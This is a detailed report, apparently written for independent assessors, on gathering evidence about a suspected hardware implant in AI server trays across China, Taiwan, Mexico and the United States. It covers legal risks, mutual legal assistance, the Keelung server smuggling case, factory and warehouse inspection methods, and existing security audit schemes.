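In March 2023, Chinese authorities raided the Beijing office of the Mintz Group, a US company that investigates businesses for clients. They detained five Chinese employees and closed the office. That summer, Beijing's statistics bureau imposed penalties of about 10.7 million yuan ($1.5 million) on the company for carrying out 37 surveys for foreign clients without approval. In March 2025, Mintz said all five employees had been released.

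The published penalty was for unapproved surveys, although the raid had led many foreign companies to fear the espionage law. Under Chinese rules, only licensed agencies may conduct surveys for foreign clients, and some of these surveys also need official approval. Asking one factory about a faulty part probably does not count as a survey, but sending the same questionnaire to 20 connector makers might. The detained employees were all Chinese, so an assessor who hires local investigators may be passing most of the risk to them.

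In September 2020, five auditing organizations, including Bureau Veritas of France and TÜV SÜD of Germany, said they would stop labor audits in Xinjiang, the region where the United States accuses China of using forced labor. Tight police control had made it almost impossible for workers there to speak freely. Converter factories elsewhere in China don't operate under those conditions, but the withdrawals show that an auditor who is allowed into a factory can still be unable to get reliable answers from the people inside.

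In 2021, the authorities closed the Shenzhen partner of Verité, a US labor-rights group, after security officers raided its office. On August 5, 2026, the Commerce Ministry added Verité and five other US organizations to its countermeasure list. It accused all six of helping the US government enforce sanctions over Xinjiang, and banned people and organizations in China from dealing with them. The ministry acted under the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of 2021, not Article 13.

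Another of the six was the Responsible Business Alliance (RBA), whose audits of labor, environmental and ethical standards are common in the electronics industry. Foxconn had completed 85 of them at 65 sites worldwide by the end of 2025 (Tu, 2026, *Foxconn expands RBA audits as AI server demand drives global factory growth*). The audits made outside inspectors familiar in factories, though they aren't designed to find an implant.

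The day after the listing, a Chinese minerals trade body told its members to stop RBA audits, training, payments and data submissions (MLex's *Chinese mineral companies urged to halt Responsible Business Alliance cooperation* (2026)). The RBA said it was complying and its operations outside China were unaffected (Responsible Business Alliance's *RBA Statement on China Ministry of Commerce Decision* (2026)).

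The ban may also bind a foreign assessor in China, since on a strict reading it covers foreign nationals while they are in the country, according to Morrison Foerster's *MOFCOM Places the Responsible Business Alliance on China's Countermeasure List* (2026). Even using the alliance's questionnaires without its involvement carries some risk, so an assessor should write new ones. But the listings are not a general ban on third-party audits, according to Pinsent Masons' *Chinese measures highlight global supply chain due diligence complexity*.

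An organization can be listed even if it works from outside China. Two of the six, Applied DNA Sciences and Stratum Reservoir, had tested cotton goods bought from retailers to find out where the cotton came from. Another, Altana, maps supply chains from trade records. Steptoe notes that a ban inside China can shut out auditors, who need factories to admit them, but can't stop Altana from studying records held elsewhere.

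A seventh US organization listed that day, Compliance Testing LLC, tests electronics, which is closer to an assessor's work. China accused it of helping the US telecommunications regulator take measures against Chinese companies (Xinhua's *China places U.S. firm Compliance Testing LLC on countermeasure list* (2026)). China's stated reason for listing all seven was that they had assisted the US government. An assessor who reports only to an AI developer is probably at less risk, but could lose access to every Chinese factory if they began regularly supplying evidence to a US agency.

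### China's reasons, and its own suspicion of foreign hardware

The Justice Ministry said Decree No. 834 filled a gap in Chinese law and that other countries had adopted similar measures. It said Article 13 was a response to illegal information gathering. Analysts quoted in China Daily's *Industrial, supply chain rule enacted* (2026) said the decree would help counter foreign efforts to contain China's technology. CTILS's *China Rolls Out Dedicated Countermeasure Provisions on Industrial and Supply Chain Security*, a Chinese legal commentary, accuses foreign governments of using labor and environmental checks as a pretext to force supply chains out of China.

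Foreign audits and supply-chain data can have this effect. US customs officers use Altana's platform to enforce the ban on goods made with forced labor. Global Times' *A GT investigation examines the funding, government ties and questionable business practices* (2026) cites US records of a further contract worth nearly $7.5 million. Global Times is a state newspaper and its article is hostile, but the contracts are real and help explain why officials might not regard a foreign auditor as neutral. A Chinese factory could likewise lose customers because of an assessor's report on a suspicious converter.

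China has also questioned a foreign manufacturer much as an assessor would. On July 31, 2025, its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in the H20, an AI chip designed to comply with US limits on exports to China. The regulator told Nvidia to submit supporting documents. It cited US lawmakers' calls for location tracking in advanced chips, and claims by unnamed US experts that Nvidia had mature technology to track chips and shut them down remotely. Its announcement included no test results.

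Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors or remote off switches. Within weeks, Chinese officials were reportedly discouraging companies from buying the H20. China's regulator could have H20 chips tested in China, but much of the evidence about their design was in the United States. An assessor in Texas who has a Chinese converter and a written denial from the factory would be in a similar position.

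In August 2026, China's Commerce Ministry opened a security investigation into imported office machines that print and copy, focusing on those whose driver or embedded software (firmware) foreigners developed, tested or maintained (Xinhua's *China launches national security probe into imported office equipment featuring foreign software* (2026)). Foreign involvement in firmware is a familiar security concern. The ministry may use questionnaires and on-site investigations, and has 12 months to finish unless it extends the deadline.

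The motive is partly commercial and political. According to Xinhua's *Experts say China's first national security investigation in foreign trade* (2026), the ministry is also examining how imports affect Chinese producers, and it announced the investigation among countermeasures against the United States. In the same week, DIGITIMES's *China halts US-based factory audits for CCC certification amid raging tech feud* (2026) reported that China had stopped its own audits of US factories for product certification.

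### Five requests to a converter factory

Suppose the assessor has found an unfamiliar chip inside a Chinese power converter and wants the factory's help. The requests below are listed from easiest to hardest. The last column is an estimate, because these requests have not been tested in any public case.

| Request | Main legal question | Who probably decides | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality certificate | Is a customer asking, or a foreign authority? | Factory's sales or quality staff | Granted |
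| Test images for one lot | Do they contain important data, personal details or another customer's secrets? | Factory's management, perhaps with a lawyer | Often granted if the ODM asks |
| Site visit | Does the factory do secret work, and could officials treat the visit as an unlawful investigation? | Factory's owner, perhaps after consulting local officials | Possible for an established customer |
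| Staff interviews | Could the answers reveal secrets, and do the interviews amount to a survey? | Factory's owner and each worker | Narrow questions, with a manager present |
| Forensic copy of the production database | May this data leave China? | Factory's owner, its other customers and the Cyberspace Administration | Refused |

The certificate is easy to get because it contains almost nothing that could embarrass the factory. The lot images are the best evidence to request because they could show whether the chip was present when the converter left the factory. The ODM can ask for them in an ordinary quality complaint, which should give the real reason, that a part doesn't match its specification. CMS thinks Article 13 may be aimed mainly at intelligence gathering disguised as commercial research, so a cover story would make a legitimate request look like espionage.

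The ODM should agree to the route, the equipment and the rules for photographs before a visit, and a Chinese lawyer should check them. The factory can then keep the visitor away from a military customer's production line, or from the bench where someone added an unauthorized chip. The assessor may have no way to tell why an area is off limits.

An interviewer can safely ask a technician which machine tested the lot or why the factory changed a part. Asking whether the security services had ever approached the factory would be far more dangerous, because a true answer might be a state secret and the question could look like espionage. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 also requires organizations and citizens to assist state intelligence work and to keep secret what they know of it.

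The assessor can draw only limited conclusions from what a cooperative factory discloses. Its records could show that a purchasing clerk bought counterfeit chips, or that an engineer approved a substitute and forgot to tell the ODM. But if a Chinese intelligence agency had ordered the change, the factory could not lawfully disclose the order and might supply a false explanation. Clean records are therefore useful evidence against a mistake or fraud, but weak evidence against an operation by the Chinese state.

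A forensic copy could include deleted entries and the times of edits, which would make altered records easier to detect. It would also include other customers' orders, workers' names and enough figures to calculate the factory's capacity. Morgan Lewis lists forensic audits that review production capacity among the riskier activities under the decree.

A Chinese forensic firm could instead copy the database inside China, calculate its hash, and leave the sealed copy with a notary. The factory would then send abroad only the entries for the suspect lot, and a Chinese expert could later check the factory's database against the sealed copy. The factory would still have to agree, and the risks under the secrecy and espionage laws would remain.

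Some of the paperwork may be outside mainland China. If the factory sold the converters through a distributor in Hong Kong, the distributor should have its own invoices and lot numbers. Decree No. 834 generally doesn't apply in Hong Kong, according to Steptoe, though the territory's own 2024 security law covers state secrets and espionage.

Acting on the evidence can create a further risk for the buyer. Article 15 of Decree No. 834 lets the government investigate foreign companies that interrupt normal transactions with Chinese suppliers or discriminate against them, if this harms or threatens China's supply-chain security. Penalties include bans on trade with China. If the hyperscaler tells the ODM to drop the converter maker, the hyperscaler should be able to cite the unlisted chip and the missing explanation. A report that recommends removing all Chinese parts would be much harder to defend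 in China, and most of those parts would have nothing to do with the finding.

For the next order, the ODM can avoid some of these difficulties by photographing, X-raying and testing samples of each lot of Chinese converters when they arrive in Tainan. The images could show that a chip was added before the ODM's staff touched the part, though not who added it in China. The assessor could then ask for the images under Taiwanese law.

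## Collecting evidence in Taiwan, Mexico and the United States

The ODM's plant in Tainan may have images of both the Chinese converters and the board from the suspect tray. Taiwanese law generally lets the ODM show its own records to an assessor. If it refuses, a prosecutor or court may be able to force it to do so, but someone must first persuade one of them to take up the case.

### Consent and compulsion

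Collecting evidence with the ODM's consent is usually faster. A quality manager in Tainan could send the images of one board on the day of the request and answer questions about them the next morning. But the ODM chooses what to send, and the request alerts anyone at the plant who has something to hide.

A prosecutor with a search warrant can arrive unannounced and take phones, deleted files and the original database. But the prosecutor needs evidence of a crime to get the warrant. The assessor may never see what the search turns up, and the search may end any cooperation from the ODM.

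In most cases the assessor should start with a narrow request and ask the ODM to keep everything else from the same weeks. If the suspects include people who control the records, such as the MES administrators, the developer should talk to the authorities before anyone writes to the plant.

| Route | Who can start it | What it can reach | Who sees the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary request | Anyone | Whatever the holder agrees to share | Whoever the holder accepts |
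| US lawsuit | Developer or hyperscaler with a legal claim | Files and premises of companies subject to US courts | The two sides, their lawyers and approved experts |
| Local criminal complaint | Usually the victim | Anything local law lets prosecutors search | Prosecutors, later the court and the defense |
| Mutual legal assistance | US prosecutors | Much the same, at another government's request | US prosecutors, under any conditions attached |

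### How one government asks another for evidence

Mutual legal assistance is the official channel by which one government obtains evidence located in another's territory. The United States has no diplomatic relations with Taiwan, so the two offices that serve as unofficial embassies signed the agreement between them. For the suspect tray, the procedure in the American Institute in Taiwan's *Agreement on Mutual Legal Assistance in Criminal Matters* (2002) would work roughly as follows:

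1. The developer reports the tray to the FBI, and US prosecutors open a criminal investigation, perhaps for computer fraud.
2. The US Justice Department writes a request in Chinese. It names the investigating authority, the suspected crime and its punishment, the evidence wanted and the purpose. For a search, it also describes the place and the items as precisely as possible.
3. The US attorney general's representative sends the request directly to the representative of Taiwan's justice minister.
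4. The Taiwanese side checks it. Taiwan can refuse if complying would harm its security, public order or similar essential interests, but has to discuss possible conditions first.
5. Taiwanese prosecutors carry out the request under their own law. They can compel the ODM to produce records and its staff to testify.
6. The records go to US prosecutors with a certificate that makes them admissible in a US court. For a seized item, everyone who has had custody of it can be required to certify its identity and condition.

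An assessor can help with the second step. US prosecutors may not know that a plant keeps repair logs, or that they should ask for records of inspection alarms that operators overrode.

Neither an assessor nor the developer can start the process, because only the two representatives can make requests and the agreement gives no private person a right to obtain evidence. An assessor could take part only if US prosecutors named them in a request as a technical expert. Taiwan has to let the people named in a request be present while its authorities carry it out, and let them question witnesses. The assessor would then be working for the prosecutors, and might be unable to tell the developer what was in the repair log if Taiwan asked for confidentiality.

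Taiwan can provide documents and testimony even if the conduct under investigation would be legal there, but it may refuse to carry out a search unless the conduct would also be a crime in Taiwan. Tampering would probably be a crime there, since Taiwanese law punishes unauthorized changes to computer data and knowingly false entries in business records. Taiwan may also share unpublished government records, such as customs files, but doesn't have to.

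The United States and Mexico signed a similar treaty in 1987. It took effect on May 3, 1991, according to FindLaw's *Mutual Legal Assistance in Criminal Matters Treaties*. It also gives private persons no right to evidence. It forbids each country's officials from exercising the other government's powers in that government's territory, so FBI agents can't search the plant in Ciudad Juárez themselves.

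Under the Mexican treaty, US prosecutors may use the evidence only for the purpose stated in the request unless Mexico agrees otherwise, whereas under the Taiwanese agreement this limit applies only if Taiwan asks for it. Mexico can also refuse a request about an offense it considers political, which might become an issue if US prosecutors accused a foreign intelligence service.

In 2013, a review group appointed by President Obama reported that foreign requests to the United States for evidence took about ten months on average. Requests to Taiwan or Mexico may be faster or slower, but a warehouse that records over its video after 30 days will have erased the footage long before most requests arrive. As soon as the developer finds the tray, it should therefore ask record holders to preserve evidence, unless doing so would warn a suspect.

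Both agreements are also limited to criminal matters. If US intelligence agencies want to know who planted a chip but don't intend to prosecute anyone, they will use other channels, and the assessor will probably hear nothing.

### What a lawsuit could add

In a US lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other and question its witnesses under oath, a process called discovery. The party that sues needs a legal claim, for example that the hardware it received doesn't match the contract, but it doesn't need evidence of a crime. The assessor normally has no such claim but could serve as an expert for the developer or hyperscaler.

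A US court can order a party to produce documents in its "possession, custody, or control", even if they are abroad. If the hyperscaler sued the Taiwanese ODM and the court had jurisdiction, the order could cover the repair log in Tainan. If the hyperscaler could sue only the ODM's US subsidiary, the two sides might spend months arguing over whether the subsidiary controls its parent's files.

Companies outside the lawsuit can receive subpoenas if they are in the United States. Such companies might include Nvidia or the company that stores the shipment loggers' data. For companies abroad, the US court generally has to ask a foreign court for help. Mexico belongs to the Hague Evidence Convention, a treaty for such requests, but restricts broad demands for documents before trial. Taiwan doesn't belong to the convention, so the US court would send a formal letter of request, which a Taiwanese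 court could decline.

Texas courts can order testimony before a lawsuit to help someone find out whether they have a claim. But the Supreme Court of Texas has held that the court must have jurisdiction over the likely defendant, so this procedure may be unavailable when that defendant is a Taiwanese board maker.

In Taiwan, a party can ask a civil court to preserve evidence before suing if the evidence might disappear. The hyperscaler could use this procedure to secure the images of one board, but it would need to know what the plant keeps to identify the images well enough for a court order.

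Companies that reasonably expect a US lawsuit have to stop deleting relevant records, so a credible threat of one may save images that the ODM would otherwise have erased. In discovery, a court can also let an outside expert read a rival customer's entries in a factory log while keeping them from the developer. Without a court order, the expert would need that customer's agreement.

The main obstacle is commercial, because a hyperscaler that needs next year's server trays has little wish to sue their manufacturer. A developer may be just as reluctant to sue its cloud provider. Many supply contracts also require private arbitration, where the parties usually get fewer documents than in court.

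### The Keelung server case

In 2026, prosecutors in the port city of Keelung investigated the secret resale of AI servers to China. The case is the best recent example of what legal compulsion can achieve in Taiwan.

On May 20, the coast guard searched 12 places at prosecutors' direction, including suspects' homes and offices in four cities. Investigators seized 50 AI servers with advanced Nvidia chips, along with phones, computers, account books, luxury cars and NT$9 million, according to Focus Taiwan's *Three detained over alleged smuggling of Nvidia chips to Hong Kong*. The next day, a court ordered three men held incommunicado, partly because they might tamper with evidence or collude with witnesses. Prosecutors accused them of falsifying the product name and destination on an export declaration. At that point, prosecutors had mentioned only a little over ten servers reaching Hong Kong.

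On June 29, investigators went to six homes and to the offices of Supermicro, its distributor Albatron and Chief Telecom, a data-center operator. Bloomberg's *Taiwan detains super micro workers in China smuggling probe* (2026) reports that a court detained two Supermicro employees and released two others on bail. The authorities also detained an Albatron manager.

The indictments followed on August 24. Prosecutors say the case began with an order for 130 Supermicro servers containing Nvidia's B300 chips. Buyers had to be on an Nvidia whitelist and document who would use the servers and for what, and they could not resell them. For orders of more than eight servers, staff from Nvidia and Supermicro also had to inspect the site.

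The buyer, Flying Tiger Technology, was supposed to install the servers in rented space at Chief Telecom. According to Focus Taiwan's *8 indicted over illegal Nvidia server exports to China* (2026), prosecutors say the defendants knew that Chief Telecom lacked the power and bandwidth for 130 servers and hid this. A manager at Nvidia's Taiwan office allegedly got the order approved by claiming that the required checks were complete. Supermicro then sold the servers in three transactions of 2, 64 and 64 units.

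Of the 130 servers, 74 reached China. Fifty went through Indonesia, 16 went directly, and eight went through Japan and then Hong Kong, according to PBS NewsHour's *Taiwan charges 9 over illegal AI server exports to China* (2026). The other 56 were about to leave for Japan when Taiwanese customs officers noticed irregularities and stopped them, Taipei Times reported. These 56 probably include the 50 that investigators seized in May, but the reports don't reconcile the two figures.

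Prosecutors charged eight people with forgery and breach of trust, and a ninth in a related case about money taken from Albatron. Another suspect, who allegedly received more than $21.2 million, was still at large. No court appears to have ruled on the charges by early December.

The prosecutors used forgery and breach-of-trust charges because breaking US export rules is not a crime in Taiwan (The Korea Times, *Nvidia worker among 9 charged in Taiwan chip smuggling case*, 2026). The government plans to change this. In June, Taipei Times' *Taiwan mulls curbs on AI chip exports to China to align* (2026) reported that it was considering much stricter controls. In October, the economy minister said AI servers would join Taiwan's export-control list, which would make unauthorized shipments to China a crime, but he gave no start date (自由時報, *台灣出手了！龔明鑫證實：AI晶片違規輸中恐負刑責*, 2026). In November, Chuang's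 *Taiwan eyes US FDPR alignment to block AI transshipment* (2026) described a plan to align Taiwan's rules with the US Foreign Direct Product Rule, which extends US export controls to some goods made abroad with US technology.

If exporters need permits, Taiwan's government will hold more records of where servers went, but it may not know whether anyone opened the servers on the way.

Supermicro says it helped the investigation from the start. In May it said it had "worked closely" with Taiwanese law enforcement before the first arrests, according to Tom's Hardware's *Supermicro says it assisted Taiwanese authorities in server smuggling bust*. In a letter to customers, *Taiwan Business Update* (2026), the company denied that anyone had raided its offices. It said it was not a target, had been giving the authorities information for several months, and had arranged access to four employees'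 desks and devices.

The company had reasons to present itself this way. *Supermicro denies that its offices were raided by Taiwanese authorities* (Morales, 2026) points out that the company's share price was at stake. US prosecutors had also charged its co-founder in a separate smuggling case. But if its account is broadly right, the company voluntarily provided some of the evidence that prosecutors obtained so quickly. An ODM that suspected one of its own technicians might also volunteer evidence.

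The case is somewhat encouraging for an assessor. Just over three months after the first searches, prosecutors had accounted for all 130 servers and charged people at several companies, even without a law against the exports themselves. A technician who took a bribe to add a chip and hid the work in the repair log might face similar charges.

However, the Keelung investigators were looking for servers that had gone to the wrong place. They needed invoices, export declarations and messages, and could count the servers they found. None of the published accounts mentions anyone checking the seized machines for altered parts or firmware. Investigators tracing an implant would need placement logs and board images from a working factory, and specialists to interpret them. Prosecutors may also hesitate to disrupt one of Taiwan's largest manufacturers when the main evidence is a chip in Texas that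 someone could have added after delivery.

The hyperscaler could file a complaint with prosecutors in Tainan without waiting for a US request. But criminal investigations in Taiwan are confidential, so it might learn little until a trial.

### Trade secrets and national security in Taiwan

An assessor who gets factory data informally, say from a helpful engineer, could be committing a crime. Taiwan's Trade Secrets Act protects information that has economic value because it is secret, if the owner takes reasonable steps to protect its secrecy. Taking or disclosing such information without permission can lead to up to five years in prison. The sentence is one to ten years if the person intends to use the information outside Taiwan, as an assessor from Texas nearly always would.

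The National Security Act adds heavier penalties for taking secrets in "national core key technologies", which include chipmaking at 14 nanometers or below. Taking them for a foreign government, or for an organization it controls, carries five to 12 years in prison. In August 2025, prosecutors used the act against three engineers accused of obtaining secrets about TSMC's most advanced chips to help a Japanese equipment maker, so its use isn't limited to cases involving China.

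Images of a server board probably aren't on the list, but records from the plant that made the accelerator chips may well be. An assessor appointed by a US agency should be especially careful with those records, because the agency is part of a foreign government.

Written consent removes most of this risk if it comes from the company that owns the information. The ODM can release its own repair logs and test results, but the board's layout may belong to Nvidia or the hyperscaler, in which case the ODM can't authorize its release. The assessor could read the layout in Taiwan, compare it with the board, and take home only a list of differences, though that list may also need the owner's approval.

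Taiwanese accounting law requires companies to keep vouchers such as invoices for at least five years and account books for at least ten. A broker's invoice for 2,000 flash chips should therefore still exist when an assessor asks about it. No comparable general rule covers inspection images or repair logs.

### Customs and factory records in Mexico

The ODM's plant in Ciudad Juárez would probably operate under IMMEX, a Mexican program that lets export manufacturers import parts temporarily without paying the normal import duty, provided they later export them, usually inside a finished product. Most parts can stay for up to 18 months. The factory has to keep a computerized inventory that matches imports with exports, to show that it hasn't sold the parts in Mexico.

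| Record | Contents | Who can normally see it |
|---|---|---|
| Customs declaration (*pedimento*) | Goods, quantity, value, origin and date | Importer, customs broker, customs and tax authorities |
| IMMEX inventory | Part numbers, quantities, matching imports and exports | Manufacturer; customs and tax authorities |
| Electronic invoice | Seller, buyer, goods, price and time of issue | Seller, buyer and tax authority |
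| Transport supplement (*Carta Porte*) | Goods, route, vehicle and driver | Shipper, carrier and tax authority |

Companies in Mexico generally have to keep tax and customs records for five years. The authorities can inspect these records in an audit, but the law requires officials to keep taxpayers' information secret, with exceptions that include criminal investigations. An assessor therefore needs the ODM's Mexican subsidiary to agree to share its own copies.

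The electronic invoices are harder to falsify afterwards than ordinary factory records, because the tax authority also has them. Anyone with an invoice's number and the tax numbers of the seller and buyer can check on a government website whether the invoice exists and whether the seller has canceled it. The assessor could use this to test the plant's account of a purchase from a Mexican broker without asking an official.

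The IMMEX inventory need not identify individual boards. Mexican customs law normally requires serial numbers for goods that have them, but exempts parts and semi-finished goods that these factories import temporarily. The inventory might show that 10,200 boards arrived from Taiwan and 10,000 left inside trays. The factory would then have to account for the other 200 as stock, scrap or returns. If someone swapped a board for an altered copy inside the plant, the totals would still match. Only the plant's MES would show which board went into which tray.

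Mexico's trade agreement with the United States and Canada, the USMCA, gives US customs officers some access to Mexican factories. If an importer claims the lower tariffs for North American goods, the officers can check the claim by asking the producer for records or visiting its plant to observe production. The producer can refuse, but the importer may then lose the lower tariff. Producers who certify that their goods qualify must keep supporting records for at least five years.

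An assessor has no right to take part in these checks, and officers must not disclose confidential information. The officers also check where parts came from and what they cost, rather than looking for tampering.

In the 2026 US–Mexico trade talks, Washington wants to limit parts from outside North America. If the talks lead to stricter rules of origin for AI hardware, factories would have to document the sources of more of their parts, perhaps including the Chinese power converters. An assessor would then have a better chance of learning who made them, if the ODM agreed to share these records. But rules of origin usually work by product type, value and production process, so the records might not identify the lot that went into the suspect tray. Stricter rules could also encourage suppliers to disguise Chinese parts as Mexican ones, which would make their records less reliable.

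### Moving final assembly to the United States

An obvious remedy is to build the servers in the United States. In April 2025, Nvidia announced plans to make AI supercomputers in Texas, with Foxconn in Houston and Wistron in the Dallas area, and expected mass production to ramp up within 12 to 15 months. Wistron chose Fort Worth for its plant, and Wiwynn chose El Paso, across the border from its factories in Ciudad Juárez.

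US prosecutors don't need another government's help to collect evidence from these plants. A grand jury can demand the final test records, and a judge can authorize a search of the repair bench. Civil courts can order a factory's owner to hand over documents and to let one side's experts in to inspect, photograph and test, even if the owner isn't part of the lawsuit. An assessor working as one of those experts could get into a plant in Fort Worth over its owner's objection, which no contract or treaty discussed above would allow in Tainan.

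Even a Texas plant may keep its MES records on its parent company's computers in Taiwan. Its technicians can still be bribed, and a developer outside the United States may worry about US intelligence agencies as much as Chinese ones.

Domestic assembly removes less of the foreign supply chain than it seems to. If the hypothetical trays came from Fort Worth instead of Ciudad Juárez, the integration plant would be under the jurisdiction of US courts and the racks would no longer cross a border. But the boards, chips and power converters would still come from the same places.

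If the Fort Worth plant photographed each board on arrival, the assessor could try to get the photograph of the suspect tray's board through a US court. If the unlisted component isn't in the photograph, someone added it in the United States, and US investigators could pursue the rest of the case there. If it is, someone added it in Taiwan or on the way, and the assessor would again need the ODM's consent or a Taiwanese prosecutor.

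Moving board assembly to the United States would help more than moving rack integration. It would bring the placement machines, optical inspection and repair benches within reach of US courts, along with any firmware loading done on the same line. A developer negotiating for "US-made" servers should therefore ask where the chips are mounted on the boards. Bare boards would remain a problem in either case. By industry estimates, the United States makes only about 4% of the world's circuit boards, and many of those are for military use.

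### The pager investigations

Investigators in several countries have only part of the paper trail for a far more serious case of tampering. On September 17, 2024, thousands of pagers belonging to members of Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group and political party, exploded in Lebanon and Syria. Walkie-talkies exploded the next day. The two attacks killed dozens of people and injured thousands. Israeli Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu later confirmed that he had approved the pager operation.

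Lebanese officials found in a preliminary investigation that someone had put explosives in the devices before they reached Lebanon. The pagers carried the brand of Gold Apollo, a Taiwanese company, which said a Hungarian firm, BAC Consulting, had made them under license. Hungary's government replied that BAC was a trading intermediary with no factory in Hungary and that the pagers had never been in the country. Press reports then linked the sale to a company in Bulgaria, but Bulgaria's security agency said the pagers had not passed through that country either.

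Taiwanese prosecutors searched several locations and questioned people connected with Gold Apollo. They found that the pagers were made outside Taiwan, and they found no evidence that anyone in Taiwan had taken part in the attack. They closed the case without charges in November 2024.

Each government could check companies, customs entries and premises on its own territory, so it could say where the pagers had not been made. None of them published the address of the workshop where the explosives were added. The companies named in the paperwork apparently served to hide its location. That December, former Israeli agents went on US television and gave the fullest public account of how the pagers were built.

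## Inspecting a factory or warehouse in person

A visitor to BAC Consulting in Hungary would have found a trading firm without a factory, whatever the pagers' paperwork suggested. A visit to the ODM's plants could answer equally basic questions about the hypothetical order, if the ODM agrees or the hyperscaler has a contractual right to send the assessor.

The 10,000 trays are already in Texas, so the assessor can't watch workers build them, but can still check whether a plant could have made the order in the recorded time. Suppose each tray has four boards, and the only suitable line in Tainan makes 500 boards a day. That line would have needed 80 days to make the 40,000 boards. If the ODM's records show that the work took only 40 days, another line or another company probably made some of the boards, and the assessor needs to trace that site too.

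The assessor can also see who can reach a board between stations, and whether technicians log repairs when they make them. If technicians skip the log during the visit, the logs for trays built earlier are less reliable. Careful logging during the visit is weaker evidence that the earlier logs are reliable, because technicians may be careful only when a visitor is present.

### Choosing the plant, the shift and the boards

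An assessor who can make only one visit should usually choose the board plant in Tainan, where placement machines, inspection cameras and repair benches are all in one building. Ciudad Juárez is the better choice if photographs show that the boards had not been tampered with when they arrived there.

The assessor should also choose which shift to visit. At night a plant probably has fewer engineers and managers on site, so technicians make more decisions alone. A visit that spans two shifts includes the handover, when half-repaired boards may sit unattended on a bench.

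The plant should not learn which boards the assessor will check until the assessor is on the factory floor. The assessor can draw 15 serial numbers at random from the manufacturing execution system and ask to see those boards, which can expose records of boards that don't exist. The assessor can then pick up 15 other boards from the line, the repair racks and the scrap bins and look up their records, which can expose boards that nobody recorded.

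A random sample of 30 boards is enough to test the plant's record-keeping. If 5% of the records were wrong, the sample would include at least one of them nearly 80% of the time. But 30 is far too few to find a rare implant. If 20 trays in 10,000 had an implant, a random sample of 30 trays would include at least one of them less than 6% of the time.

### Following boards through the line

The assessor should watch a few boards go through the whole process. They can photograph each bare board before the first machine places a part on it, note its serial number, and find the same board again at inspection, electrical test and firmware loading. This may take a day or more, because boards wait between stations.

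At each station the assessor should look at the MES on a live screen rather than a printout, which someone could have prepared in advance. If a board reaches the electrical test at 14:20 and the MES already shows its result from 13:50, a clock may be wrong or someone may be entering results without running the test.

The assessor should also test the inspection machines. Factories commonly keep a few faulty boards to check that their machines still catch known defects. The assessor can ask an engineer to add a spare part to a scrap board, in a place where the design has none, and run the board through optical inspection. If the machine passes the board, the plant's clean inspection results for the suspect tray are weak evidence that nobody added a component by hand.

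At the repair bench, the assessor should ask a technician to show the last three repairs and their log entries. The assessor can also ask where replacement parts come from, who may take a board away from the line, and what technicians do when the MES is down. If they write repairs on paper and type them in later, the ODM may have paper logs it forgot to mention.

The firmware engineer should be able to show where the station gets its code and who can replace the file. The assessor can bring the hash of the official release and compare it with the hash of the file on the station. A match shows only that this file was the official one on that day, so the assessor should also ask for the station's history of file changes.

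Workers may speak more freely without a manager in the room, and the assessor should bring an interpreter who doesn't work for the ODM. A technician who describes a shortcut could lose their job, so the assessor's report should not identify who said what. In China, even these interviews carry legal risks, and a manager will probably insist on attending.

If the assessor finds a board with an unexplained part, they should leave it untouched, photograph it, and have it sealed in a bag that both sides sign. Otherwise the ODM could later suggest that the assessor added the part.

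### The warehouse and the loading dock

Finished racks may wait for days in a warehouse that has fewer cameras and staff than the production line. The assessor should walk around the warehouse after working hours, find out which doors open without a badge, and look for places the cameras don't cover.

An assessor should count the plant's unused seals. If the plant bought 500 numbered seals and used 430, it should have 70 left. Someone who took a seal from this stock could open a truck and reseal it, but they would also have to change the seal number on the shipping papers.

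Returned goods are easy to overlook. A tray that a customer sent back may re-enter production after a repair, even though it has been outside the factory's control. The assessor should ask how the plant records returns and whether their parts can go into new trays. The scrap area also matters, because someone could take a board from it and use it as the base for an altered copy.

At the dock, the assessor can note one truck's seal number and departure time and later ask the trucking company and the hyperscaler what they recorded when it arrived.

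### Four existing audit schemes

An ODM may offer a certificate from an existing scheme instead of a visit.

Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of products such as chips and smart cards, comes closest to what the assessor needs. It has seven assurance levels, and evaluators must visit the site for the third level and above, according to *Scheme Note 31* (2020) from CSEC, the Swedish certification body.

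*Development Environment Visit* (2016), from France's cybersecurity agency ANSSI, describes the procedure for a site visit. A licensed laboratory first reviews the documents and draws up a program for the visit, which a steering committee must approve. The laboratory also tells the government's certifier the date at least a month ahead. On site, evaluators interview staff, check records and watch demonstrations. They look at alarms, access rights, networks, staff reliability and the handling of visitors and cleaners. An opening meeting settles whom they will interview, which ensures those people are available but also gives them some warning.

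Plants can also obtain a site certificate. TrustCB, a certification company, offers one to chip factories, firmware developers, and integration and test facilities that contribute to certified products. In Taiwan, Germany's information-security office (BSI) has certified three Amkor sites as a wafer test center (BSI (2025)) and a United Microelectronics chip factory (BSI (2025)). Amkor is one of Nvidia's packaging partners, but neither certificate shows that Nvidia's chips passed through the certified sites. No AI server factory is known to hold a site certificate, but an assessor should check BSI's *Complete lists* of certified sites, and other countries' lists, before assuming that none does.

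The Open Trusted Technology Provider Standard (O-TTPS), also the international standard ISO/IEC 20243, directly covers malicious tampering and counterfeits. But assessors judge a company's processes and use its products only as examples, according to The Open Group's *Open Trusted Technology Provider™ Standard (O-TTPS)* (2023). The company first decides whether to assess itself or hire a recognized assessor of its choice, according to The Open Group's *How to Apply for Certification*. If it hires one, it also proposes the example products and assembles the evidence. In Intertek's *Anatomy of an O-TTPS Third-Party Assessment* (2020), one of the scheme's assessors describes the work as a review of submitted files and mentions no site visit.

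The scheme's public list, The Open Group's *O-TTPS Certification Register*, has 17 entries with an outside assessor and more than 100 self-assessments. It includes a Foxconn affiliate for sockets it makes for IBM, and Flex's Mexican subsidiary for two products called Lothal and Atollon. Delta, which may make the power converters in Nvidia's racks, assessed itself for an IBM product. Dell's self-assessment covers its IT infrastructure products, which may include AI servers, but names no factory. Quanta, Wistron, Wiwynn and Supermicro are not listed. The newest entry dates from July 2024, and some companies are still listed as "certified" after their renewal date, so an assessor should confirm any entry with The Open Group.

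SCS 9001 is a supply-chain security standard from the US-based Telecommunications Industry Association (TIA). The company being audited and its auditor agree on the sites and dates in advance, and a first audit usually takes two to four business days, according to TIA's *SCS Audit Process*. The annual follow-up takes a third as long (TIA's *SCS 9001*), or about a day. Auditors review processes, interview staff and look for evidence that the company follows its own rules.

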